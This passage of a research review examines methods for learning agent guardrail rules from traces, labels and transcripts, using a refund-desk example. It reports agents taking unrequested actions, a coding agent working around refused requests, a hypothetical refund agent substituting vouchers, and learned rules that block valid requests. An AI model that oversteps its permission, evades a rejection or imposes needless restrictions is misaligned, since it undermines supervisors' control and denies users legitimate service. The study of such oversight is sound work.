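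The robot results have a more serious problem. AutoSpec's headline F1 scores of 0.980 and 0.933 probably measure how well the rules fit the traces they were learned from. Ma and colleagues report testing the rules on held-out traces, but the expert rules missed 35 unsafe robot traces and had a recall of 0.327, which implies that the test included 52 unsafe traces, as many as in the whole collection. The two F1 scores are also identical to those the paper reports on the traces used for learning.

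A separate experiment gives a better estimate. AutoSpec learned rules from 70% of the traces and was tested on the remaining 30%, scoring an F1 of 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots. The robot test had only 30 traces, so a few different traces could change the result noticeably. Its scores are consistent with catching 16 of 18 unsafe traces and raising four false alarms. Both F1 scores are still well above those of the expert rules. For robots, the evidence no longer favours AutoSpec over the language-model classifier, which scored 0.881, although the two may not have been tested on the same traces.

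The code test was also easier than real work would be. The researchers had the language model write safe programs that resembled the risky ones but didn't trigger the security predicates. AutoSpec builds its rules from those same predicates, so the data were partly designed to let its rules separate safe programs from risky ones. This didn't fully work, since the expert rules still flagged 31 safe traces. But when AutoSpec started from a rule that never fired, one round of repair raised its F1 on the learning data from 0 to 0.815, which suggests that the predicates already nearly separated the two groups. The code traces also average only 1.4 events, so they hardly test rules about the order of events.

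AutoSpec depends heavily on the experts who supply its predicates. Without a predicate such as "identity verified earlier", the solver will use whatever other predicates happen to separate the labelled cases. If most of the rejected refunds were large, it may learn a limit on the amount. Ma and colleagues point out that counterexamples no edit can fix are a sign of a missing predicate. No such counterexamples will appear if an irrelevant predicate happens to fit the labels.

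This dependence lets people read and correct the rules. Ten practitioners rated AutoSpec's rules 4.8 out of 5 for how easily they could improve them, compared with 2.7 for the classifier. A manager who reads the exception "unless a package manager makes the call" can object before the rule takes effect.

### Rules proposed by a language model

VEPA, the guardrail with the eight-field event record described earlier, doesn't need expert rules or hand-made predicates like AutoSpec's. Nguyen and colleagues start it with no rules and have a language model propose them. Each rule allows or refuses an action when every test in a list of tests on the record's fields is true. For example, a rule could refuse an action if the data is confidential and the recipient is outside the organisation. If no active rule applies, the policy abstains and another system, such as a language-model judge, can decide.

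VEPA learns in rounds:

1. The current rules decide a batch of new events, and reviewers then label some of them.
2. A language model sees the rules, the events they got wrong and examples they got right. It proposes a patch that can add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules.
3. An ordinary program checks that the patched rules are valid and that no two of them conflict.
4. VEPA repeats the previous two steps for up to 30 patches. It scores each valid patch on how well it repairs past mistakes and on how well it preserves past correct decisions, and chooses the patch whose lower score is highest.
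5. A rule in the chosen policy starts making decisions only after enough labelled events support it.

Two rules conflict if they make opposite decisions and some possible event satisfies both. Suppose the language model proposes "allow refunds under £50" and "refuse refunds to unverified customers". Both rules apply to a £40 refund for an unverified customer, so the program rejects the patch and returns that case as an example. The language model can then limit the first rule to verified customers. Each field has a fixed list of values, so the program can find a conflict even if no customer has ever made such a request.

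A rule can be free of conflicts and still be wrong, which is why the fifth step asks for evidence. Suppose that labelled events agree with a rule $s$ times and contradict it $c$ times. If every error rate $q$ was equally likely beforehand, then afterwards

$$q\sim\mathrm{Beta}(1+c,\;1+s).$$

The rule becomes active when the median of this distribution is at most 0.05. That takes 13 supporting events if there are no contradicting events, about 32 if there is one and about 51 if there are two. Later contradictions can deactivate the rule.

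This is a weak requirement. After 13 supporting events and no contradictions, the probability that the error rate is above 5% is $0.95^{14}$, or 0.49. Reducing that probability to 0.05 would take 58 supporting events. The count also includes the events that prompted the language model to write the rule. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the evidence look stronger than it is, and suggest the stricter alternative of counting only later events.

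The requirement is too strict for rare disasters. A rule against deleting a customer's purchase history would stay inactive until reviewers had labelled 13 such deletions as wrong. VEPA lets its users set a lower threshold for refusals than for permissions, although the experiments used the same threshold for both. A shop should lower the threshold for refusals or write such rules itself.

Nguyen and colleagues compared VEPA with AGrail and LiSA, two guardrails that store lessons as text for a language model to interpret. The tests used recorded agent runs from three safety and security benchmarks (3,293 examples in total) and normally revealed half of the labels. After ten rounds on a mixture of the three benchmarks, VEPA had an F1 of 0.86 (the average of the scores for "allow" and "refuse"), compared with 0.80 for LiSA and 0.78 for AGrail. When reviewers labelled only 5% of events, VEPA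 scored 0.79 and the best alternative scored 0.74.

These comparisons count only the events that VEPA's active rules decided, which favours VEPA because it can abstain on hard cases. By the end of the separate benchmark tests, its rules covered between 80% and 89% of events. A version of VEPA that used a language model to decide the remaining events also scored highest on the full set.

The conflict check matters more than the evidence requirement. Removing the program that checks patches lowered F1 on the full mixture by 0.13, compared with 0.03 for removing the evidence requirement.

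When Nguyen and colleagues flipped each revealed label with probability 0.1, VEPA scored 0.81, AGrail 0.77 and LiSA 0.76. When they corrupted a tenth of the labels, but only among examples of prompt injection, VEPA scored 0.83 and the best alternative 0.81. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, as in the first test, about a tenth of the events will contradict even a perfect rule. The rule's estimated error rate will settle near 0.10, above the limit of 0.05, so VEPA should eventually deactivate it. The first result is therefore hard to interpret, because they report how accurate the active rules were but not how many events those rules still covered.

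Random errors are also easier to handle than consistent ones. If a supervisor always approves unverified refunds for customers who sound annoyed, the wrong labels are consistent, and thirteen of them could activate a rule that allows such refunds.

### Predicting what a user will permit

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that predicts whether a user would let an agent share a piece of personal data. It learns from the user's past decisions and those of similar users. Its labels record what a particular person allowed, whereas AutoSpec and VEPA treat labels as facts about whether an action is acceptable.

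They recruited 205 people in the United States and asked them to imagine training a personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about permissions, drawn from eight areas such as health, travel and finance. Each question described a task, such as retrieving last year's tax details, and the data a tool requested for it, such as a social security number. People could choose to always share, share this time, refuse this time or never share. In five questions, the assistant also requested unnecessary data.

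The prediction system combines a language model with a collaborative filter, the kind of program that online shops use to recommend products. The language model receives the user's age group, education, attitudes to AI and privacy, and past decisions. The filter finds people who made similar decisions and predicts that the user will agree with them. The system adds the filter's most confident predictions to the language model's instructions.

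On questions it hadn't seen, the combined system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, compared with 84.4% for the language model alone and 83.3% for the filter alone. Always answering "allow" would have scored 69.3%, because users allowed sharing in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions. When the system had a user's background and attitudes but no past decisions, it scored 66.9%, worse than always answering "allow". Adding past decisions on one to four tasks raised the score to 77.7%.

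The system would have shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the user had refused, and withheld it in 14.8% of the cases where the user had agreed. Its accuracy rose to 94.4% when it decided only the quarter of requests it was most confident about and left the rest to the user.

Accuracy varied a lot between people and types of data. It averaged 69.7% for the fifth of users who were hardest to predict, and was 49.0% for one user who tended to share data about travel and health but not about shopping and finance. The system was always right about fitness goals but only 59.1% accurate for payment details, where it refused 87.5% of the requests users had allowed. It therefore did worst on some of the data people care about most, although caution about payment details may be sensible.

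The test also left out many of the harder decisions. Wu and colleagues used only the answers "always" and "never", which on average made up less than half of all answers. They excluded cases where people wanted the assistant to ask again, although these are the most likely to depend on the circumstances.

Above all, the accuracy figures measure agreement with the user, and users make mistakes. Nearly all participants (97%) agreed at least once to share data that the task didn't need. When they wrongly believed that the data was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time. A model that predicted their decisions perfectly would repeat these mistakes. Similarly, a model that learned from a supervisor's refund decisions would also learn to approve refunds that the supervisor shouldn't have approved.

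### Approvals given out of habit

Approving requests is repetitive, and people pay less attention to it over time. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the requests AI agents send them. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee stopped caring because the requests all seemed similar. Another read nothing when a deadline was three hours away. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, but a system that learns from approvals does this.

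*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured how often people approve actions they never asked for. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent for a day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group of 35 set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which deferred the decision. In this group the agent carried out 148 of 245 overreaching actions, and participants had approved 133 of those 148.

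A program that learned from these approvals would therefore get 133 unrequested actions labelled as acceptable. Some participants may have been happy with the extra actions, but an approval looks the same whether the person agreed with the action or didn't read the approval request.

Reviews of AI-written code show a similar trend. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in public software projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient about all code. But approval of the agents' code may have risen because the code improved, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality.

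Even an attentive reviewer may lack the information to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval prompts show a command but not its effects, and gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. A supervisor who sees only `issue_refund(5512, 40)` has the same problem, because the call doesn't show whether the operator verified the customer.

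Fewer manual approvals don't always mean less supervision. According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced users of the coding agent Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching the agent work instead of reviewing each approval request. If so, an interruption is a more useful label than an approval.

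A simple model shows how much habit weakens the evidence from an approval. Suppose that 10% of an agent's requests break a rule. The supervisor approves a share $h$ of all requests without reading them and judges the rest correctly. The probability that an approved request breaks a rule is then

$$\frac{0.1\,h}{0.1\,h+0.9}.$$

If the supervisor skips reading 10% of requests, the probability that an approved request was prohibited is 0.011, so an approval is good evidence that the request was acceptable. If the supervisor skips 80% ($h=0.8$), the probability is 0.082, only slightly below the 0.10 before the approval. Repeated approvals help only if the supervisor sometimes reads that kind of request. If the supervisor never reads requests for small refunds, for example, all of them will be approved. Even with $h=0.8$ and independent decisions, a prohibited kind of refund would receive 13 approvals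 in a row with a probability of about 1 in 18.

In this model a rejection is conclusive evidence that the supervisor read the case, because a supervisor who doesn't read never rejects anything. A shop should therefore give rejections more weight than approvals. It could also record whether the supervisor opened the case and how long the decision took, and give less weight to approvals that took only a second.

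The reason for a rejection may be unclear. If a supervisor rejects an £80 refund to an unverified customer, the problem could be the amount, the missing check or the choice of order, and a method such as AutoSpec will select whichever predicate best fits the other labels. Salerno and colleagues note that it may also be unclear whether the person is rejecting one action or the whole approach. One of their interviewees refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued the work another way. Similarly, a refund agent could respond to a rejection by sending a voucher for the same amount. The supervisor can prevent both misunderstandings by adding a short reason, such as "no money or vouchers until we know who this is".

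## Extracting rules in natural language from transcripts

When a supervisor rejects a refund by saying "no money or vouchers until we know who this is", they have stated a rule that a language model can apply directly. AutoSpec could use this rule only if someone had already written a predicate for verification, and VEPA could use it only if the rule fitted the fixed values of an event's fields. Prose doesn't have this limit, so it can express clear instructions that few people would think to write a predicate for in advance, such as "don't accept a customer's annoyance as proof of identity".

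*Coloring Between the Lines* (2025), which is about robots that adapt to their users, treats such a constraint as a function whose adjustable part is text. In simplified notation,

$$c_\theta(x)=\text{LM}(x,\theta),$$

where $x$ is a proposed action with its circumstances and $\theta$ is a piece of prose. A language model reads both and judges whether the action is acceptable. To learn the constraint, a model reads labelled past cases and writes a new $\theta$. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, had already fitted statistical models with short descriptions as parameters, improving the descriptions in rounds.

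A shop could also ask its operators to write down their rules, but people often can't explain what they know. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) had language models describe experts' knowledge from records of the experts' behaviour. These descriptions improved novices' decisions more than the experts' own explanations did.

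### From recorded cases to written rules

The most detailed test of this approach in a business comes from Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Policy*. At a major Chinese logistics carrier, auditors handle appeals against decisions about who is liable for damaged parcels. They approve or reject each appeal and assign it to a category. The researchers extracted the auditors' rules in three steps:

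1. Software recorded two auditors' clicks, typing and web pages, and divided the recording into 555 cases by parcel number.
2. A model that reads both images and text turned each case into a structured record of the systems consulted, the auditor's observations, the reasoning and the decision. This worked for 476 cases.
3. A language model wrote rules from these records. The resulting document has 62 rules about which systems to consult, how to sort the cases, and when to approve or reject an appeal.

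The second step needs some caution because a recording of clicks doesn't contain an auditor's reasons, so the model has to reconstruct part of the reasoning in each record. A shop can reduce the guesswork by having operators briefly note why they made a decision.

The first version of the rules didn't help. Five language models used them to decide 111 appeals and agreed with the auditors 69.2% of the time on average, compared with 70.3% without rules and 73.3% with five worked examples. The auditors had rejected 31 of the appeals, so approving every one would have scored about 72%.

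### Repairing the rules from errors

Zha and colleagues then improved the rules in rounds. AutoSpec repairs symbolic rules in a similar way, but here both the rules and the repairs are prose:

1. A language model applies the current rules to a batch of cases with known decisions.
2. The researchers, or a second model, classify each error. A rule may be missing, a rule may be wrong, or two rules may conflict.
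3. They group errors that have the same cause and write one change for each cause.
4. They rerun earlier cases with the changed rules and undo the changes if accuracy drops too far.

At the refund desk, a missing rule might be one for customers who paid with a gift card. A wrong rule might require a postcode when operators also accept a code sent by text message. The rules "Refund broken goods immediately" and "verify the customer before refunding" conflict when a customer who hasn't been verified reports a broken kettle.

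Grouping the errors matters because one mistake can cause several others. For the same reason, *RIMRULE* (2026), which extracts rules from failed tool use, instructs the model to write rules only for original reasoning errors and to ignore the errors that follow from them.

Over eight rounds, the process found three "trap rules", which the first pass had missed:

- The auditing system shows a parcel's current liability code, which a reviewer may have changed during the appeal. An earlier repair had told the model to reject cases with a "shared liability" code, and accuracy dropped from 90% to 70% when new cases contradicted this. A new rule, to judge by the reviewer's words instead of the code, brought accuracy back to 90%.
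- A comment that starts with "C:" means that the reviewer is reassigning liability, which amounts to approving the appeal. No manual mentioned this.
- Headquarters may respond to an appeal by doing something other than what the appellant asked for. This doesn't count as approval.

The third rule shows the advantage of writing rules in prose. A program would need a predicate for whether an action grants a particular request, while a language model can compare the text of the action with the text of the request. The first rule depends on whether the customer was verified when the operator issued the refund, so the refund log needs to record their status at that time, not just their current status.

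Zha and colleagues argue that no single pass over the records could find such rules. Their results don't establish this, because a single pass with a better model or a larger sample might have found them. The errors were still useful for deciding where to look.

The repaired rules scored 78.9% on the 111 cases that the researchers had used to repair them. On 40 new cases, however, the repaired rules averaged 75.1% and the original ones 76.4%, so the gain in approval decisions disappeared. The repaired rules were still better at assigning categories, with 52.2% correct compared with 36.4%.

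Repairs can also overcorrect. The team applied the method to a public test on hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts. The first repair made the model better at recognising hearsay, but Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on statements offered for another purpose, which aren't hearsay, fell from 93% to 50%. A second repair raised it to 100%. The final average of 92.2% across three models isn't a clean test result, because the first repair was partly based on errors in the test cases.

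The regression check should catch this kind of damage, but it needs enough cases. An automated version of the method reran 15 cases after each round and undid the changes if accuracy fell by more than two percentage points. Each case counted for 6.7 points, so a single additional error undid the whole round. Removing the check made no clear difference to approval decisions and improved category accuracy by about five points.

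Small batches also miss rare rules. To have a probability of $1-\delta$ of seeing at least one example of an error that occurs at rate $\varepsilon$, one needs about

$$n=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

cases. For a probability of 95%, this means 30 cases if the error occurs in one case in ten and about 3,000 if it occurs in one in a thousand. Repairing rules from errors is therefore a good way to find common misunderstandings and a poor way to find prohibitions that seldom matter.

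### Compiled and prompted rules

A rule document can go into a language model's instructions, or a programmer can turn it into code. At the carrier, a person wrote the rules as 1,193 lines of Python and kept improving them during 22 days of use. The program did not call a language model to make decisions. The table compares it with Claude Opus 4.6 on 993 production cases and a separate set of 139 cases. Each cell gives, in order, accuracy, the F1 score for rejections, and the share of the auditors' rejections that the method caught.

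| Method | 993 production cases | 139 separate cases |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 74.6%, 0, 0% | 77.0%, 0, 0% |
| Model with a minimal prompt | 43.8%, 0.32, 52% | 82.7%, 0.60, 56% |
| Model with the first rules | not reported | 74.1%, 0.53, 63% |
| Model with the repaired rules | 69.8%, 0.17, 12% | 77.2%, 0.65, 90% |
| Compiled rules | 79.6%, 0.50, 39% | 74.1%, 0.33, 28% |

On the production cases, the compiled rules scored 9.8 points higher than the repaired rules did in a prompt. However, the developers had tuned the code on these cases and added rules to it during deployment, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compiling. On 1,462 production cases not used for tuning, the code scored 77.3%, compared with 76.6% for approving everything. The code's 95% confidence interval is 75.3% to 79.3%, so its advantage could be due to chance.

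The code's main weakness, which its accuracy does not show, is that it approved most of the appeals that auditors had rejected. According to a comment in the program, it should err towards rejection, because someone can review a rejection later but an approval is irreversible. Instead, it approved any case without clear evidence either way.

On the 139 separate cases, the code did worse than approving everything, and the model with a minimal prompt did best. Zha and colleagues explain that they had fitted the code to usual production traffic, and that one kind of case was about seven times as common in the smaller set. But the difference between code and prose can't fully explain the gap between the columns, because the same model with the same repaired rules caught 12% of rejections in one test and 90% in the other. The input format may be part of the reason. In another test, giving the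 model a compact record instead of about 6,000 characters of raw web page raised its accuracy from 65.7% to 79.6%.

Compiling prose rules into code can also lose some of them. One prose rule was to reject an appeal if an earlier audit had settled the point and the appellant offered no new evidence, but the relevant part of the code omitted it. The code missed 23 rejections in the smaller set, and methods that used prose rules caught 22 of them. Adding the rule would have improved accuracy on that set by about six points, but by less than two on the production cases, which was below the team's threshold for making a change. A team that chooses rules by average accuracy could drop a rare but important prohibition in the same way.

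The labels may also make the system look better than it is, because auditors saw its recommendation before deciding and some may have gone along with it. Zha and colleagues call this the most important caveat for anyone who evaluates a system this way. A shop should have its supervisors decide at least a sample of cases without seeing the agent's suggestion.

*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) combines code with prose. It turns a written policy into a Python program that sends a small language model narrow questions about a case. Ordinary code does the counting and combines the answers. For the refund desk, code could look up whether `verify_identity` had succeeded, and a small model could answer "Did the operator promise a refund in the chat?". Across four policy tasks, this design had the highest average accuracy of the methods compared, and its decisions changed less between repeated runs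 than those of large reasoning models. But because it starts from an existing policy, it can make an extracted rule easier to apply without showing that the rule is right.

The choice matters more for prohibitions than for advice. *Formal Skill* (2026) points out that a paragraph of instructions can't force an agent to verify something before finishing. A program between the agent and the refund tool can enforce that check.

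### Authority displacement

The first rules made some strong models worse. On the 139 cases, Opus 4.6 dropped from 82.7% without rules to 74.1% with them, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 84.2% to 77.0%. Zha and colleagues call this "authority displacement" and suggest that a model follows an explicit rule even when its own judgement would have been better.

The precision and recall figures for Opus show that nearly all of the lost accuracy came from false alarms, as one would expect if the rules for rejection were too broad. Of the 32 appeals that auditors had rejected, Opus caught 18 without rules and 20 with them, but the number of acceptable appeals it rejected rose from 10 to about 24.

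Weak models can benefit from the same rules. Kimi K2.5 improved from 50.4% to 73.2%, although this was still below the 77.0% scored by approving everything. A model's strength doesn't fully predict how the rules affect it. Without rules, GLM-5 did nearly as well as Opus, yet it improved by 3.8 points with them. Rules from the automated repair process brought Opus back to 80.6% on average, close to its score without rules.

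Similar losses occur with "skills", instruction documents that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. *The Regression Tax* (2026) compared agents with and without skills in nearly 6,000 runs on office tasks. Skills helped with some tasks but caused failures on others that the agents solved without them. The best skills did better than the rest mainly because they caused fewer of these failures. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) attributes some failures to skills that didn't apply to the task and finds that agents become less efficient mainly because of unnecessary steps.

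A shop should therefore count the cases that a new rule breaks as well as the cases it fixes. It can also limit when the agent sees a rule. *Decision Context* (2026) recommends learning rules only from failures and corrections, and showing the agent no rules when its behaviour doesn't need to change. Some rules depend on information that arrives during the case. "Don't refund after a failed identity check" can't apply until the check returns a result, so the system should look for relevant rules again after each tool call.

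### Decision procedures and prohibitions

The carrier's rules tell an auditor what to decide in each kind of case, whereas a prohibition identifies something an auditor must never do. An auditor who rejects an appeal is doing their normal job, not correcting a breach. The accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with the auditors' decisions. They don't measure how often the system did something an auditor wasn't allowed to do.

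Methods that look for the most common sequence of steps make this difference especially clear. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2024), in *Unsupervised Extraction of Dialogue Policies from Conversations*, use a language model to label each turn of a chat with a short phrase, such as "bot asks for account number". They merge similar labels and join them into a graph, in which the weight $w(e)$ of a link $e$ is the number of times one step followed another. The main procedure is the path whose least common link is as common as possible:

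$$P^*=\arg\max_{P}\ \min_{e\in P} w(e).$$

Suppose that in a refund log, a look-up leads to an identity check 9,600 times, the check leads to a refund 9,500 times, and a look-up leads straight to a refund 300 times. The method selects the path through the check because even its least common link occurs 9,500 times, compared with 300 for the direct path. But the 300 direct refunds could be breaches, or the customers could have already passed a check by phone. The method would also select a path through a courtesy note that operators add only out of habit.

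Sreedhar and colleagues also look for digressions, such as when a customer has forgotten an account number. These make the procedure more complete, but the graph still doesn't show which departures from the procedure are forbidden.

Procedures and prohibitions also leave different evidence in transcripts. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026), a test of agents' memory, treats them separately. In one task, the history mentions once that the function `eval()` is banned after an incident, and the agent passes if it avoids that function later. In another, nobody states the procedure, but four past cases follow the same steps. A method that keeps only frequent patterns could learn the procedure and miss the ban. *KUPAS MASTER* (2026), which extracts the knowledge of experienced practitioners, sensibly records a habit only if it recurs across cases and separates explicit prohibitions from preferences.

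"Verify first" is partly a procedure and partly a prohibition. *HINTBench* (2026) calls such rules "procedural constraints", which an agent breaks by taking an authorised action without a required check. Transcripts can show that the check usually comes first, but an analyst needs the corrections, reversals and stated reasons discussed earlier to establish that a refund without it is prohibited.

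Research on skills mostly measures how well agents follow procedures. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Agent Skills* that skills worked mainly by giving the agent a stable sequence of steps (65.7% of the cases they analysed) and rarely by supplying missing knowledge (4.5%). An organisation's unwritten prohibition is a kind of missing knowledge, so good average results with skills are weak evidence that an agent will learn it.

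### Workflows from support conversations

Extracting a complete workflow means finding the branches as well as the usual path. Choubey, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Turning Conversations into Workflows*, tried this on the public collection of support chats described earlier. The researchers kept the staff's written manual for the test and had language models reconstruct its workflows in three steps:

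1. A small language model extracts the customer's request, details such as the order number, and the steps the operator took.
2. For each kind of request, the method selects the conversations whose extracted steps are closest to the average. GPT-4o did best with 75.
3. A language model writes questions and answers about the selected conversations, such as "What is the next step if there is no system error?". It then uses them to write the workflow.

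To score an extracted workflow, they split the true workflow into all its possible scenarios. In each scenario, a simulated customer talks to an agent that follows the extracted workflow, and another model checks whether the case ends as the manual requires.

With a simple prompt, the workflows that GPT-4o extracted from the real chats handled 46.7% of scenarios correctly, averaged over kinds of request. Adding the questions and answers raised this to 58.6%. The best of the eight models tested, o3-mini, reached 61.2%. On artificial chats in which every operator followed the manual exactly, GPT-4o scored 86.5%, and an agent given the true workflow scored 96.9%. These models are old, and current ones would probably do better, but the difference between real and artificial chats suggests that operators' mistakes cause much of the difficulty.

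Many of the remaining errors concerned conditions. If the manual required agents to ask for the membership level only when there was no system error, models often wrote a fixed sequence that always included this step. If it allowed either a full name or an account number, they usually kept only one. Their instructions also had agents look up the shipping status in the system when the manual required asking the customer. This last mistake appeared even with error-free chats, so Choubey and colleagues attribute it to the models' existing knowledge.

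The test may not show whether a workflow has missed a prohibition, because it checks the outcome of each case. A workflow that leaves out an identity check could still pass if the simulated customers are who they say they are, so the test would need to include impostors to reveal the omission.

Selecting typical conversations also works better for learning procedures than for learning prohibitions. Choubey and colleagues found that choosing the most varied conversations gave worse results because it brought in more operator errors. But conversations in which an operator refuses a request or explains an exception are likely to be unusual. A shop should therefore collect typical conversations to learn the procedure, and search separately for refusals, corrections and exceptions.

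In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) extracted workflows on a much larger scale, from about 350,000 transcripts of real support calls. They grouped similar sequences of steps into 858 clusters and had a language model write a skill for each. Another round of model checks corrected errors and removed poor skills, leaving 130, from which experts chose 80.

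The model corrected errors including missing identity checks and unauthorised disclosure of information. These corrections make the skills safer to use, but harder to interpret as evidence of what operators do. A model that adds an identity check because support desks normally have one hasn't learned that rule from the transcripts. A shop should mark such additions so that a manager can see which rules came from its operators and which from the model's general knowledge.

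### Successes, failures and labels

The transcripts that a model sees also affect the rules it writes. Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces*, compared three kinds of evidence while keeping the extraction process otherwise almost the same. The traces came from an agent based on GPT-5.4, which had attempted each task ten times without a skill. For each skill, another run of the same model read up to 50 traces from up to ten tasks:

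- The success-only set contained five successful runs of each task, all from tasks the agent usually completed.
- The labelled mixture contained three successful and two failed runs of each task, from tasks the agent completed between three and seven times out of ten.
- The unlabelled mixture contained the same runs without the outcomes.

The model used each set to write either a workflow plan with ordered steps or a description of the records, states and policies involved. New runs then tested these skills on other tasks. The table shows the percentage-point change in success rate for support tasks in five businesses. Without a skill, the agent succeeded 48.9% of the time across all five and 51.0% at the online retailer, where the tasks included returns and refunds.

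| Evidence | Workflow plan, all five | Description, all five | Workflow plan, retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | +2.4 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Labelled mixture | +3.8 | +2.9 | +7.1 |
| Unlabelled mixture | +1.0 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

Averaged over both kinds of skill, the labelled mixture scored 2.4 points higher than successes alone and 3.1 points higher than the unlabelled mixture, and both differences are statistically significant. The first difference may be partly due to the tasks, because the successes came from easier ones. The second comparison used identical traces, but the instructions to the model also changed slightly. On a second benchmark of professional work such as law and banking, neither difference was clear.

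Kang and colleagues also tried unlabelled traces chosen at random, the kind many companies have, and found no clear improvement in any of the five support businesses. A company that can't label all its transcripts would probably do better to label a few similar cases with different outcomes.

Labelled traces can help a model infer the right rule, but they don't prevent it from inferring a wrong one. In two hotel tasks, labelled traces taught the agent to charge a group booking as a single payment. It succeeded in all ten runs, compared with none using the skill from unlabelled traces. In one car-insurance task, however, the skill from labelled traces required a signed form before adding an excluded driver to a policy. The model had taken this requirement from a case in another US state, and the requirement blocked a valid request in all five runs. With the skill from unlabelled traces, the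 agent succeeded in four of five. A shop that operates in several countries should therefore include examples from each and record where each case took place.

These results measure whether agents complete tasks, not whether they obey constraints. In the support tests, a run succeeds if the final records match the expected ones. An agent that issued a refund before verifying the customer could leave the same records as one that verified the customer first. To learn "verify first", a shop would have to label the out-of-order run as a failure even though the customer received the correct refund.

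### The refund rule in prose

A model that reads the refund desk's transcripts could describe the same rule in several ways:

| Version | Rule |
|---|---|
| Too narrow | Before refunding a broken kettle, ask for the customer's postcode and email address. |
| Too broad | Do nothing with an order until the customer has passed an identity check. |
| Usable | Do not issue a refund or voucher unless an identity check earlier in this case confirmed that the customer placed the order. If the result is missing or unclear, run the check or ask a supervisor. Looking up an order and saying where a parcel is do not require a check. |

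The narrow version copies details from Dana's chat. It doesn't cover a broken toaster or what to do if the postcode is wrong, and it doesn't distinguish how she checked the customer's identity from why she checked it.

Every day, operators tell unverified customers where their parcels are, which the broad version would forbid. Language models seem prone to this kind of error. *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (2026) found that models asked to revise safety rules tended to make them stricter without support from the specification. In one example, a requirement that a value be above 0 became a requirement that it be between 0 and 8.

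The usable version of the rule lists the prohibited actions, the condition that permits them, and what to do when the record is incomplete. It requires verifying the person who placed the order, so verifying one customer doesn't permit a refund on another's purchase. Its exception for parcel enquiries comes from other tasks in the log, and its ban on vouchers from the supervisor's stated reason.

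Each part should come with its evidence. Kang and colleagues instructed their model to list the traces that supported each conclusion, the number of different tasks they came from, and any contradictions. For the refund rule, the list should also include the opportunities to skip the check, any corrections, and the reasons operators gave. The transcripts may still leave some questions open, such as whether a check by phone counts or whether an operator may promise a refund before verifying the customer. The model should refer these questions to a manager instead of answering them itself.

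## Testing inferred rules and applying them

Before applying the desk's inferred rule, "no refund or voucher before a successful identity check", to any customers, the shop can estimate how many acceptable refunds it would block and which breaches it would miss. A manager can't tell either from reading the rule, even if they agree with it.

### Holding out cases, operators and tools

The usual test is to learn a rule from a random sample of cases and check it on the rest. This is too easy because the same operators appear in both sets. Suppose a shop learns from a team of ten whose trainer taught them to read the order back to the customer before every refund. The habit appears in both sets, so a rule that requires it raises no false alarms. If the shop instead checks the rule on a held-out team with a different trainer, it blocks most of that team's refunds, which suggests that the rule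 describes a habit rather than a requirement. Holding out a team can't detect a habit that every team shares.

Zha and colleagues recorded only two auditors at the logistics carrier and divided the cases at random, so tests on those cases can't show whether the rules describe the carrier's policy or the two auditors' habits.

Rules also go out of date. Ma and colleagues, who developed AutoSpec, point out that companies keep updating their models, adding tools and rewriting prompts, so a rule that once worked well may start to block harmless work or miss new hazards. Holding out the most recent weeks tests for this. (The carrier's compiled rules scored 76.8% on a later week, close to their 77.3% on earlier held-out cases.)

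The shop can test how its rules would handle a new tool by hiding an existing one. It removes every voucher from the traces, learns the rules, and then checks whether they block a voucher for an unverified customer. A rule that names only `issue_refund` won't block it, but a rule against giving unverified customers "anything worth money" might. If the rules fail this test, the shop could require a person to approve every call to a tool that is newer than the rules.

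### Recovering a hidden policy

Testing on held-out logs reveals false alarms better than missed violations, because ordinary work contains few violations. Researchers also can't use the logs to count the rules a method missed, since nobody has the full list. They can measure this by hiding a known policy from the method and checking how much of it the method recovers. The study that reconstructed workflows from support chats did this with one written manual, and *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) does it with the records of whole businesses.

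The researchers took customer-service policies for an airline, a retailer, a telecoms company and a bank, and split each into atomic facts, statements that can be checked separately, such as the amount of a fee. Language models then wrote records of the kind a business might keep these facts in, including support transcripts, email threads, spreadsheets and recorded calls. The researchers checked that every fact could still be recovered from the records, and removed any amount, date or policy claim that had no basis in the original material. This produced 2,868 records, with more than 5.5 million tokens in the text files alone.

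A coding agent, called the developer, receives the records for one task and has up to eight hours to build a customer-service agent. Simulated customers then talk to the finished agent. A conversation passes if the agent leaves the database in the right state and gives the customer the right information. Agents built by the best developer, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, passed 23.9% of conversations, compared with 82.2% for agents built by an expert who knew the policy and worked with a model.

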